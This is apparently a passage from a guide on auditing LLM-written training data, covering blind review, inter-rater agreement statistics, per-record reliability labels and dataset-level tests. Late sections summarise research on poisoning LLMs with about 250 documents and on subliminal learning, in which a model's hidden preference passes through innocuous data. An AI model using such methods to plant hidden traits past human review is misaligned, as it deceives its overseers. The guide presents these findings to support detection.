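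Finding no errors in the blind subset would be less informative, because 30 clean records are compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5 percent. The company could also ask for only the critical fields, such as severity and advice, and use the time saved to cover more records.

To improve the data rather than estimate an error rate, the company can use blind annotation where mistakes are most likely. Berzak and colleagues found that the damage came mainly from cases where a reviewer approved one parser's output and the other parser's output was different. Judges preferred the human annotation 74 to 85 percent of the time in those cases, but only 52 to 58 percent of the time when both parsers gave the same output.

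The researchers therefore suggest that people review the answers on which several programs agree and annotate the rest from scratch. A company could do this with two LLMs, but it should check whether they make the same mistakes, which is quite possible if they were trained on similar text.

### Hiding who wrote the record

In source-blind review, the expert sees the record but isn't told whether a person or a model wrote it. The company could have other pharmacists write 100 records in the same format, then mix them with 100 of the model's and have reviewers judge all 200.

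This keeps reviewers' opinions of AI, which mattered a lot in the emissions experiment, from affecting their verdicts. It also provides a baseline. Eight rejections among the model's records are less worrying if reviewers also rejected seven of the pharmacists' own. With 100 records of each kind, however, the difference between the two rejection rates could easily be off by seven percentage points, so only a large gap would be convincing.

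Hiding an answer's source from reviewers does not prevent anchoring, because they still see the answer. The students who edited the parsers' output did not know where it came from, and they still accepted too much of it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians received written advice. Wrong advice made them less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

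The records also have to look alike. A reviewer could recognize the LLM's records by their stock phrases or unusually complete sentences, so the company should format both sets the same way and afterwards ask the reviewers to guess the source of each record.

### Answering the question again

Blind annotation is simple for a severity grade, because two grades either match or they don't. It is harder for free text, where two pharmacists could write equally good advice to a prescriber without sharing a sentence, so a word-by-word comparison would be useless.

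The expert can instead answer the question themselves. *XL-DocBench* (2026) is a test set of questions about very long documents, such as annual reports and clinical guidelines, with a median length of 211 pages. A pipeline of models produced 3,550 candidate questions with answers. Then 194 experts answered the questions again using the full documents, marked the pages and passages that supported each answer, and flagged anything ambiguous. The team kept only 2,104 candidates, or 59.3 percent, after this step. It later removed another 585, mainly because they were too easy, which left 1,519.

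The experts rejected about two in five candidates, so the check was clearly more than a formality. But the 59.3 percent pass rate doesn't directly measure the models' accuracy, because a question could also fail for being ambiguous or lacking enough support, and the experts repaired some answer formats. They also corrected the evidence. Answers in the final set rest on 2.3 pages on average, whereas the pipeline had listed 9.1.

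For the advice field, a pharmacist could use the two drug names to write the list of recommended actions that the checklist requires. Another person would then compare this list with the actions in the model's text, so differences in wording would no longer matter. The check is blind only if the pharmacist finishes the list before opening the model's advice.

### When dependent verification is enough

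Dependent verification is reasonable when the aim is to repair records rather than measure how many are wrong. Correcting a record usually takes less time than writing a new one, and each error the reviewer corrects improves the data. Dependent verification also suits fields that can be checked against a single source, such as a drug's name or dose, provided the reviewer has to look up the value each time. Even then, reviewers will miss some errors. Participants in the emissions experiment missed 18 percent of the mistyped or invented numbers.

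Reviewing the model's answer can also support an estimate of the error rate if the company has measured how many planted errors its reviewers catch on the same screen and corrects the upper bound accordingly. Without such a test, it is a poor basis for an estimate. It is also unsuitable for producing an answer key to evaluate the model that made the suggestions, or for finding what the model left out.

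The drug-data company could use both methods. Its pharmacists could correct the 400 HIV records with the model's answers in front of them, because the company already suspects that many of those answers are wrong and wants to fix them. For the random sample used to estimate the error rate, the pharmacists should at least grade the severity and list the recommended actions before they see the model's answers.

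## Agreement between reviewers and reliability labels on records

If both pharmacists judge the same 100 records separately, the company can compare their verdicts with each other as well as with the model's answers. A second reviewer catches some of the errors the first missed, and a disagreement often exposes a checklist item that the two interpret differently. Agreement is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how many records they rejected and what they had seen before they decided.

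### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of records on which two reviewers gave the same verdict. Two people who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, whether or not they read the records. Cohen's kappa (κ) tries to correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if both reviewers kept their pass rates but chose the records to reject at random. If one passes a share a of the records and the other a share b, then

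Pe = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose two pharmacists review the same 100 records and each rejects one, but not the same one. They agree on 98 records, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.98. The agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.9802, which gives a kappa of −0.0002/0.0198, or about −0.01. The negative kappa means that their agreement is slightly worse than chance, even though they agree on 98 percent of the records.

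If both reviewers pass all 100 records, observed agreement (Po) and the agreement expected by chance (Pe) are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. If only one reviewer passes every record, kappa is zero, even if the other rejects just one. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, kappa was 0.000 on some tasks where one annotator gave the same answer every time.

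Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once more than about 60 percent of the items fall into one category. A dataset good enough to release should have a pass rate well above 60 percent, so its kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most records.

For an audit, though, the low value is less paradoxical than it looks, because kappa depends on whether the reviewers reject the same records, and two pharmacists who each reject a different one have given no sign that they do. Two rejections are also too few to judge whether the pharmacists were careless. If each had rejected two records, including one that both rejected, they would still have agreed on 98 records, but kappa would have been 0.49.

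### Alternatives to kappa

Two other measures stay high when nearly everything passes, because they assume less agreement by chance. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that a guessing reviewer is equally likely to pass or fail a record. Chance agreement is then always 50 percent, so

PABAK = 2Po − 1.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that reviewers guess only on hard records, and that few records are hard if nearly all get the same verdict. If q is the average pass rate of the two reviewers, AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but with

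Pe = 2q(1 − q).

The chance-agreement term in Gwet's AC1 can't exceed 0.5. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet argued that chance agreement should never be higher than that.

The table compares the measures for 100 records.

| Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass everything | 100 percent | undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
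| One passes everything, the other rejects one | 99 percent | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Each rejects one, none in common | 98 percent | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Each rejects two, one in common | 98 percent | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Each rejects ten, nine in common | 98 percent | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the pharmacists clearly recognised the same faults, while the third row gives no evidence that they can recognise any. PABAK and AC1 are nevertheless the same in both rows. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found that AC1 stays very close to percent agreement when the reviewers agree only on passes. Two people who passed every record without reading it would score a perfect 1 on both measures.

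*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one category dominates. This is reasonable for measuring how consistently people apply a scale, but less helpful in an audit, where the main worry is that reviewers pass too many records.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes a comparison that shows how much AC1 can obscure. Scientists judged whether individual points in reviews of research papers were correct, and two of them judged each of 908 points.

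| Source of the review | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 84.7 percent | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI | 87.6 percent | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The AC1 values are nearly the same, but the kappas differ widely. When one scientist rejected a point from a human review, the other also rejected it only about one time in five, compared with about half the time for points from AI reviews.

Verbal grades can also cause confusion, because the same ratings can earn different grades depending on the statistic used. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one set of psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, the first value is "moderate" and the second is "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two measures are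 not comparable and that the scale is inappropriate for AC1.

The simplest solution is to publish four counts: the records both reviewers passed, those both rejected, those only the first reviewer rejected, and those only the second rejected. Readers can then calculate whichever agreement measure they prefer.

### FinReasoning

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinReasoning*, published almost enough to do this. They used the model DeepSeek-V3 to generate 4,800 test items about financial research, and two financial experts independently marked every item valid or invalid. The experts agreed on 4,624 items, or 96.3 percent. One of them (A) rejected 321 items and the other (B) rejected 419. The four counts follow from these figures:

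| | B: valid | B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| A: valid | 4,342 | 137 |
| A: invalid | 39 | 282 |

Expected agreement is 0.8575, so kappa is 0.743. The paper gives 0.7454 because of a small error in its expected agreement. AC1 would be 0.96.

This is good agreement by the usual standards, and the hundreds of rejections make the result fairly precise. But the experts agreed much less about the faulty items than about the sound ones. Both experts rejected only 282 (62 percent) of the 458 items that at least one of them rejected.

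The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many faulty items both experts missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose every rejection was right and the experts missed faults independently. A caught 282 of the 419 items that B rejected, or 67 percent, so A's 321 rejections should be about 67 percent of all the faulty items. The total is then

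321 × 419 / 282 ≈ 477,

which means that about 19 faulty items got past both experts. That is probably too low, because people tend to miss the same errors. The method also needs some rejections in common. If the pharmacists each reject one record and it isn't the same one, the formula divides by zero, and the company learns nothing about what they both missed.

### Why reviewers can agree and be wrong

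If the model labels a severe interaction "moderate" and both pharmacists pass the record, it counts as a success on every measure of agreement. Such errors are more likely if both pharmacists saw the model's answer first. They could also make the same mistake by using the same outdated reference work.

Reviewers who confer will agree even more often, but only because one has persuaded the other. *Move Fast and Mend Things* therefore reports the agreement measured before the annotators resolved their differences. Zhu and colleagues also calculated kappa from the experts' independent verdicts, although the experts later discussed every disagreement. The drug-data company should save both pharmacists' verdicts before they talk and calculate agreement only from those verdicts.

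Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 automatic judges, made by giving three prompts to each of seven language models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.36. The correction for clustered errors in a sample divides 21 by 1 + 20 × 0.36, so the 21 judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.8 independent votes.

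Low agreement is often easier to interpret. For *CodeGraph* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026), a model labelled about 145 million code files with features such as their algorithms and their "paradigm", or general style of programming. Three people judged each label in a small sample. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.153 overall and −0.111 for the paradigm labels. An automatic judge then accepted 93 percent of the paradigm labels in a larger sample, the highest rate of any category. It is hard to know what that 93 percent measures if people can't agree on which paradigm labels are right.

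### What a reliability label should record

A dataset usually comes with a single statement about its quality, such as "verified by experts". Reliability labels replace this with an account of what happened to each record. For the drug data, a label could have these parts:

| Part of the label | Example |
|---|---|
| Checks made | Severity and advice checked, the other 18 fields not checked |
| Reviewer | Pharmacist 2, with no role in building the pipeline |
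| What the reviewer saw | Severity graded blind, advice reviewed with the model's text in view |
| Standard used | Checklist version 1.3, with the edition of the reference work |
| Outcome | Severity passed, advice corrected |

The outcomes should include "cannot tell" and "not checked", since a blank could mean either. If software or a model did a check, the label should include its name and version. The company also needs to link each label to one version of the record, because a later edit can introduce an error that nobody has checked for.

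A label limited to "high", "medium" or "low" quality loses most of this information. A user who cares about severity grades can't tell whether reviewers checked the severity grade of a record labelled "high".

### Checked records and checked batches

The pharmacists examined 100 records from a batch of 20,000 and found no errors. Calling the other 19,900 records "expert-verified" would be false, so each should have a label such as "not individually checked; no errors found in a random sample of 100 from this batch".

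An error rate estimated from a sample of the batch may not apply to a particular record. In the earlier example, 1.6 percent of all records were wrong, but 30 percent of those about HIV medicines were. A label giving an error rate below 3 percent would badly mislead a user who looks up an HIV drug.

An individual check doesn't make a record certain, but it does improve the odds. Suppose 2 percent of the records are wrong, and a pharmacist catches 75 percent of errors and raises no false alarms. The chance that a record is wrong after it passes is

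0.02 × 0.25 / (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98) = 0.5 percent,

compared with 2 percent for a record that nobody has checked.

### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, and labelled the records by the outcome of the check. Experts had reviewed the questions before the test's release, but outsiders later reported many errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

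Zhai and colleagues checked each question in two stages. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then reviewed all the evidence. A question counted as verified only if both its wording and its answer were sound. The researchers used the models' attempts to find suspicious questions, but did not treat agreement among the models as proof of a correct answer.

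In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. The repairs could correct a question but not change what it tested.

| Label | Questions | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 668 | Correct as first published |
| Revised | 1,143 | Faulty, then corrected and checked again |
| Uncertain | 689 | Not settled with the evidence and expertise available |

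More than 668 of the 2,500 questions (27 percent) had been right, because some of the revised questions needed changes only to their explanations, which don't affect a model's score. Many of the uncertain questions may also be fine. Each uncertain question comes with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it, which is much more useful than deleting the question or guessing.

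The revisions raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 33.4 to 43.3 percent on all text-only questions, and from 14.4 to 52.5 percent on those whose wording or answer had changed. The gains suggest that many original answers were wrong. They are weaker evidence that the new answers are right, because models helped to flag questions and suggest repairs, which could have moved some answers towards those that models tend to produce.

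### SynthAVE

The *SynthAVE* dataset has 12,726 records. Each contains a description of an invented product, a claim about a feature such as its colour, and a label showing whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 11,310 records without human review because most of the 21 automated judges agreed with the original label. An expert decided the other 1,416. Running the judges cost about 290 dollars in total.

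An expert then audited 400 of the accepted records. None of the 100 with a unanimous vote needed correction, but 12 of the 300 with a split vote did, or 4 percent. Split votes made up 59.2 percent of the accepted records, and accepted records 88.9 percent of the dataset, so

estimated error rate = 0.889 × 0.592 × 4 percent = 2.1 percent,

or about 270 records.

The researchers place *SynthAVE* at the upper end of silver on an informal scale of label reliability. Trusted experts check and settle gold-standard labels one by one. Silver-standard labels come from a consensus or a very reliable automatic method, and bronze-standard labels come from rules of thumb or weak models.

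The 2.1 percent estimate and its published 95 percent interval, 1.0 to 3.3 percent, both assume that the unanimous records contain no errors and that the expert was always right about the 1,416 disputed ones. But 100 clean records are compatible with an error rate of up to 2.95 percent. That rate would add about 136 bad records and bring the total to 3.2 percent, before allowing for chance in the split-vote sample. The dataset would still be good with 3.2 percent of its records wrong.

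Scarinci and colleagues label the records more informatively as expert-adjudicated, independently audited or automatically accepted. Nobody inspected 10,910 of the records, or 86 percent, which a user could not learn from the label "silver" alone. The labels also help direct further checking. All the estimated errors are among the roughly 6,700 accepted records with a split vote, so an expert could check those before the unanimous ones.

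### Labels for different ways of checking

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, surveyed datasets of software security flaws and had a language model draft a structured record for each of 111 papers. One author compared 80 of the records with their papers, field by field. The other 31 came from a separate pipeline, and the researchers first screened these for signs of conflict, such as a value that contradicted the quotation supporting it. Three authors then independently judged every conflict. A field in each record shows which way it was checked.

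The three authors agreed 96 percent of the time on average, with pairwise kappas between 0.47 and 0.65. The screening led them to correct only one value. They then checked every field in the same 31 records and found 19 of 372 values wrong, or 5.1 percent. All 19 were in the provenance field, which shows whether people or an AI wrote the code in a dataset. The pipeline had filled in "mixed" by default.

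The provenance field was wrong in 19 of 31 records, or 61 percent, while the other 11 fields had no errors in 341 checks. A single label for the whole record would have made the sound fields look unreliable or the provenance field look better than it was, which is a good argument for labelling fields as well as records. The provenance errors had one cause, so the researchers could correct them throughout the dataset.

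The case also shows that looking only for conflicts can miss errors, because a plausible default value may not conflict with anything. Nong and colleagues warn that no such screen can detect an error that two versions of a record share.

### Filtering, weighting and reporting by label

Users can filter a dataset by its labels, for instance by keeping only records whose severity grade a pharmacist has checked. Pennino and colleagues kept the automatic judge's verdict on each *CodeGraph* label so that users could decide how strict to be. But filtering can change what a dataset covers. The revision stage of *HLE-Verified* covered only five fields, including mathematics and physics, so engineering and the humanities have many uncertain questions and no revised ones. Dropping the uncertain questions removes much of those two subjects. Keeping only unanimous records in *SynthAVE* would probably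 favour the easy cases.

Weighting keeps every record but gives the doubtful ones less influence. It makes sense if the weights come from measured error rates, such as the 4 percent for split votes in *SynthAVE*, since weights based on the labels "gold" and "silver" would be guesses.

Reporting results separately for each label is often the safest choice because it discards nothing. A developer testing a model on *HLE-Verified* could report a score for each of the three groups of questions. If a new model beats an old one only on the uncertain questions, the improvement may not be real. Scarinci and colleagues similarly advise users to ignore differences between systems of less than about two percentage points, since label errors could account for them.

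### Labels based on a model's confidence

The cheapest way to label 20,000 records is to ask the model how sure it is of each one. A record might then carry the label "95 percent reliable" although nobody has checked it. Zhai and colleagues compared seven models' stated confidence with how often they were right. The typical gap, depending on the model, was 32 to 63 percentage points on the corrected version of the whole test and 27 to 47 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The questions were unusually hard and the models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the gap on drug interactions could be much smaller, but the company would have to measure it.

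Stated confidence contains some information. When the researchers fixed faulty wording in questions, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points.

The company could turn confidence into a reliability label by using it to stratify the pharmacists' sample. The label would then give the error rate the pharmacists found in the record's confidence group and the number of records they checked there. The model's own figure would go in a separate field with a name such as "model confidence". Scarinci and colleagues did much the same with their judges' votes. A unanimous vote was only a promising sign until an expert had checked 100 of the records that received one.

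## What correct records leave open about the trained model

Suppose the drug-data company pays the pharmacists to check all 20,000 records, and they rightly find every one correct. A model fine-tuned on those records can still give bad advice, because what it learns also depends on how often each kind of record appears and which kinds are missing. Reviewers don't check this when they judge records one at a time.

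### Duplicates, gaps and skewed labels

Suppose every record meets the checklist, but 6,000 of them describe the same few interactions of warfarin, a common blood thinner, in slightly different words, and none covers a new diabetes drug. The model will be trained on those warfarin facts repeatedly, and its answers about the diabetes drug will be guesses. A pharmacist might notice the repetition, since a random sample of 100 would include about 30 warfarin records, but the checklist doesn't cover it. No sample of the records can show that the diabetes drug is missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) names questions that differ substantially from the training data as a frequent source of model errors.

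LLM-written data are especially likely to be repetitive. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) measured the average similarity between pairs of examples in several datasets, using 10,000 examples from each. Conversations that a model had made up were much less diverse than real ones that a model had only rewritten. Diversity is a property of the whole dataset, so a reviewer can't pass or fail a single record on it.

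Labels can be skewed as well. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), four LLMs labelled more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm. They were instructed to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure. People then labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions. The table shows how many of the 500 got each label.

| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
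|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: "Other" | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment: "Neutral" | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful: "Yes" | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic: "Yes" | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

On average, the LLMs missed 79.9 percent of the hateful comments and 75 percent of the sarcastic ones. Pramanik and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to fall back on a default label. That can't be the whole explanation, because people had the same instruction, and Claude used "Other" and "Neutral" less often than the people did.

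A pass rate alone would not have shown that the average LLM did little better than a labeller who answered "No" every time. The LLM agreed with people about hate speech on roughly 92 percent of the comments, and the labeller would have agreed on 91 percent.

The skew also affected models trained on these labels. When the researchers tested some of the best ones on the human-labelled comments, accuracy on hate speech and sarcasm was about 92 percent. But macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No", was only about 0.44, below the roughly 0.48 that a model would get by always answering "No".

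The LLMs' labels were often wrong by the human standard, but correct records can be skewed too. Suppose the reference work accepts either closer monitoring or a lower dose for many interactions, and the LLM always recommends monitoring. The pharmacists would rightly pass every record, but a model trained on them would rarely suggest a lower dose.

### A few hundred records among a million

So far we have assumed that every record is correct. In practice, the company checks only a sample, and a few harmful records outside it can affect the trained model more than their share of the dataset suggests.

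Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with deliberately harmful documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a hidden fault at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of harmful examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

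If a dataset of a million records contains 250 such records, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^300 = 7 percent.

About 93 percent of 300-record samples would include none of the 250 harmful records. A clean sample of 300 gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the share of bad records, which in a set of one million still allows 10,000, 40 times as many as the experiment needed. For a 95 percent chance of drawing even one of the 250, reviewers would have to check about 12,000 records. At five minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the record as harmful.

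If the company's dataset of 20,000 contained 250 such records, they would make up 1.25 percent of it, and a sample of 100 would miss all of them only 28 percent of the time.

The researchers designed their documents to teach the same unwanted behaviour, so these experiments do not show that 250 ordinary mistakes would ruin a model. An attacker would also have to get such documents into the data, for example through web pages from which an LLM extracts facts. But a few wrong records can matter even without an attacker. If only four records cover a rare pair of drugs and two are wrong, half of the training data on that pair is wrong.

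### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that have no apparent connection with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt, or standing instruction, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
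2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, without the instruction. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats. The student named cats 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all of its parameters, and 87 percent of the time when they used the smallest version of LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An expert could have read every list and found nothing to object to.

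The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. Feng and colleagues found that with 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly to the student whether they used LoRA or adjusted all the parameters. This showed that an earlier conclusion in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* was too strong. In that paper, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer when they adjusted all the parameters, and concluded that LoRA was the cause.

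Nief and colleagues also found that the preference mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed. In one setting, a student trained on lists from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent when tested without one. The original model mentioned them in 9 percent.

A shared base model seems to be the most important condition for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences passed between two model families, Qwen and OLMo, in either direction. For example, an OLMo student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that preferred tigers named tigers 6.2 percent of the time, down from 11.3 percent before training. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

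Ordinary prose can carry a preference from one model family to another more easily than numbers can, even after filters have removed every mention of the thing preferred. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work that found subtle traces of the preference in such prose, which people and LLM judges could often identify. A reader may therefore be able to notice the preference in prose, though apparently not in numbers.

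When the training data are lists of numbers, the signal may lie at least partly in the statistics of the whole set rather than in any particular record. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones that kept only part of the original information, and these still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) later reported the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) also found it in image generation, where a generator that used a student model to read its prompts drew the student's animal more often than before.

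The drug-data company faces this risk mainly if it fine-tunes the same base model that wrote the records. If someone had previously tuned the LLM to favour one manufacturer's products, it might write 20,000 accurate records and still pass on some of that preference. This is speculative, because most experiments, including those of Feng and colleagues, have used simple preferences such as a favourite animal. Using a different base model to write the records would be a sensible precaution, but the possibility of subliminal learning isn't a good reason to reject a dataset.

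### Random errors and repeated errors

A dataset does not need a 100 percent pass rate to be useful, because models can tolerate a fair number of random errors. The best recent comparison for LLM-written data comes from Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a small model on 2,818 examples to choose among given options, such as which department should handle a message. Then they repeated the training with some labels deliberately wrong:

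| Wrong labels | Type of error | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Random | −0.2 points |
| 20 percent | Random | −3.4 points |
| 40 percent | Random | −8.7 points |
| 20 percent | Always the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 points |

Repeated errors reduced the trained model's performance more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri used their test data to decide which options were easily confused, so the true gap may be smaller.

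Even random errors can harm a trained model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) corrupted the answers in the training data of three models. With 20 percent of the answers wrong, the models lost 0.6 to 3.7 points at judging whether a review was positive and 1.8 to 7.1 points at answering questions about a passage. With 40 percent wrong, they lost 9 to 37 points on the reviews. Typing errors in the input text usually made little difference, which supports treating a misspelt brand name as a peripheral error.

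Random errors probably do less harm than consistent ones because their effects on the model conflict, while a consistent error gives it a pattern to learn. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions were random, the largest of the four main models gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, a modest preference given that 50 percent would mean none, and smaller models showed no preference. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the largest model's figure was 49 percent.

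Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which a program scores a model's answers and training reinforces those with high scores. They conclude that the pattern of scoring errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment, reversing the scores on 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final result in mathematics only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. In another, the program wrongly rewarded answers that used the word "python", and the model's success rate fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. The comparison with training on a fixed set of records is loose, because a model can't exploit wrong facts in those records in this way.

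LLM-written data tend to contain the more harmful kind of error. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that models trained on an LLM's labels failed systematically on rare categories and soon stopped improving as the researchers added data. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a model learned to find names in text from an LLM's labels, and about 79 percent of the names it missed were in places where the LLM had also made an error. Some of that overlap could come from names that are hard for any model.

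A pass rate does not distinguish unrelated errors from errors that follow a pattern. If 400 of the drug records, or 2 percent, are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average in either case. The effect on the trained model could be small if the errors are unrelated. But if all 400 records label severe interactions of one class of drugs as "moderate", the model will probably learn to do the same. This is another reason to trace the error in each rejected record to its cause.

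Random errors may also do more harm when a model is learning drug facts than in the tasks in these experiments. A model that sorts messages can learn the right pattern from other examples, but if only one record covers a pair of drugs and it is wrong, no other record can correct the error.

### An adviser that learned its records' mistakes

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, traced errors from the training data into a finished model. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 2,676 conversations between students and an adviser on studying abroad. Every conversation passed automatic format checks, but nobody checked the facts. Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,274 of the conversations and compared it with the original model on 50 questions from the remaining conversations.

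After fine-tuning, the model's answers were more similar to Gemini's, so by that measure the training had worked. But an LLM judge that did not know which model had written which answer preferred the original on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model on nine. Hosen also checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four confident errors by the fine-tuned model and none by the original. One error was that international students in Australia would be eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They are generally not eligible and must buy private cover.

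All four kinds of error were already in the training data. One record contained the false claim that Medicare eligibility begins after 12 months, so the model had learned the false premise but not the exact wording. Hosen had an LLM judge examine 40 random training answers to estimate how common errors were. It found clear factual errors in 11 (27.5 percent), or 16 (40 percent) counting less certain cases. With a sample of 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 55 percent, and no person checked the judge's verdicts.

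The link between the records and the four errors is stronger evidence than that rate because it rests on official sources, but it comes from only one training run. To separate the effect of the data from that of fine-tuning itself, researchers would have to compare the two models on topics where the training records are correct. Hosen names this comparison as the next step.

### Testing the whole set

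The company should use software to count near-duplicates, the records for each drug and the share of each severity grade across all 20,000 records, which takes minutes. These counts are useful only when compared with an outside standard. To find missing cases, the company can take a list of severe interactions from a reference work that the LLM did not use and check how many have a record. To find skewed labels, it can compare the LLM's grades with the ones the pharmacists gave blind. In *MultiSoc-4D*, 500 human labels were enough to reveal the skew.

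*Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model for semiconductor engineering, builds such a standard into its data. Its developers drew up a tree of topics from standards and reference works, then linked every generated example to the topics it covers, so they can see which topics have few examples or only easy ones.

A random sample will usually miss rare bad records, so finding them requires searching every record. Software can flag recurring odd phrases, records unlike the rest, and severity grades that differ from a second model's. The pharmacists then read only the flagged records. This search finds only the problems its designers thought to look for, so the company should also store the source passage, prompt and model version behind each record. If someone finds a bad record, the company can then trace others with the same origin.

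### Testing a trained model

The most direct test is to fine-tune a model on the data and compare it with the original model on questions from an independent source. *Micius-Flash* does this on a small scale and traces each failure to one of three causes, which need different repairs: missing topics, the wrong level of difficulty or faulty records.

The test questions must come from outside the process that produced the training data. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) found that when the training and test data shared systematic errors, accuracy appeared to stay high even though the models had become worse. The company could ask pharmacists who have not seen the records to write 300 questions from a separate reference work.

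The total score can rise even when the model gets worse on some topics. Suppose the original model answers 240 of the 300 questions correctly and the fine-tuned one answers 264. If ten of the 36 remaining errors concern one class of drugs, and the original model answered those ten questions correctly, the records for that class need another look.

Some test questions should be unrelated to drug interactions, because fine-tuning can also change other behaviour. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that fine-tuning removed models' safeguards against harmful requests. Answer quality also fell with human-written data but not with synthetic data, so the loss of safeguards would be easier to overlook in that case.

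Hidden preferences are harder to test for. Feng and colleagues recommend asking about the preference directly and counting how often it appears in answers to everyday requests, such as "Tell me a short story". Many of their student models did not name the preferred animal when asked for a favourite but mentioned it in other answers. The test should use the same training method and system prompt as the final product, since either can make a preference appear or disappear. A small training run may also understate the problem, because transfer grew with the number of different examples.

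Amjith and colleagues identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model they tested by examining its parameters, without prompting it.

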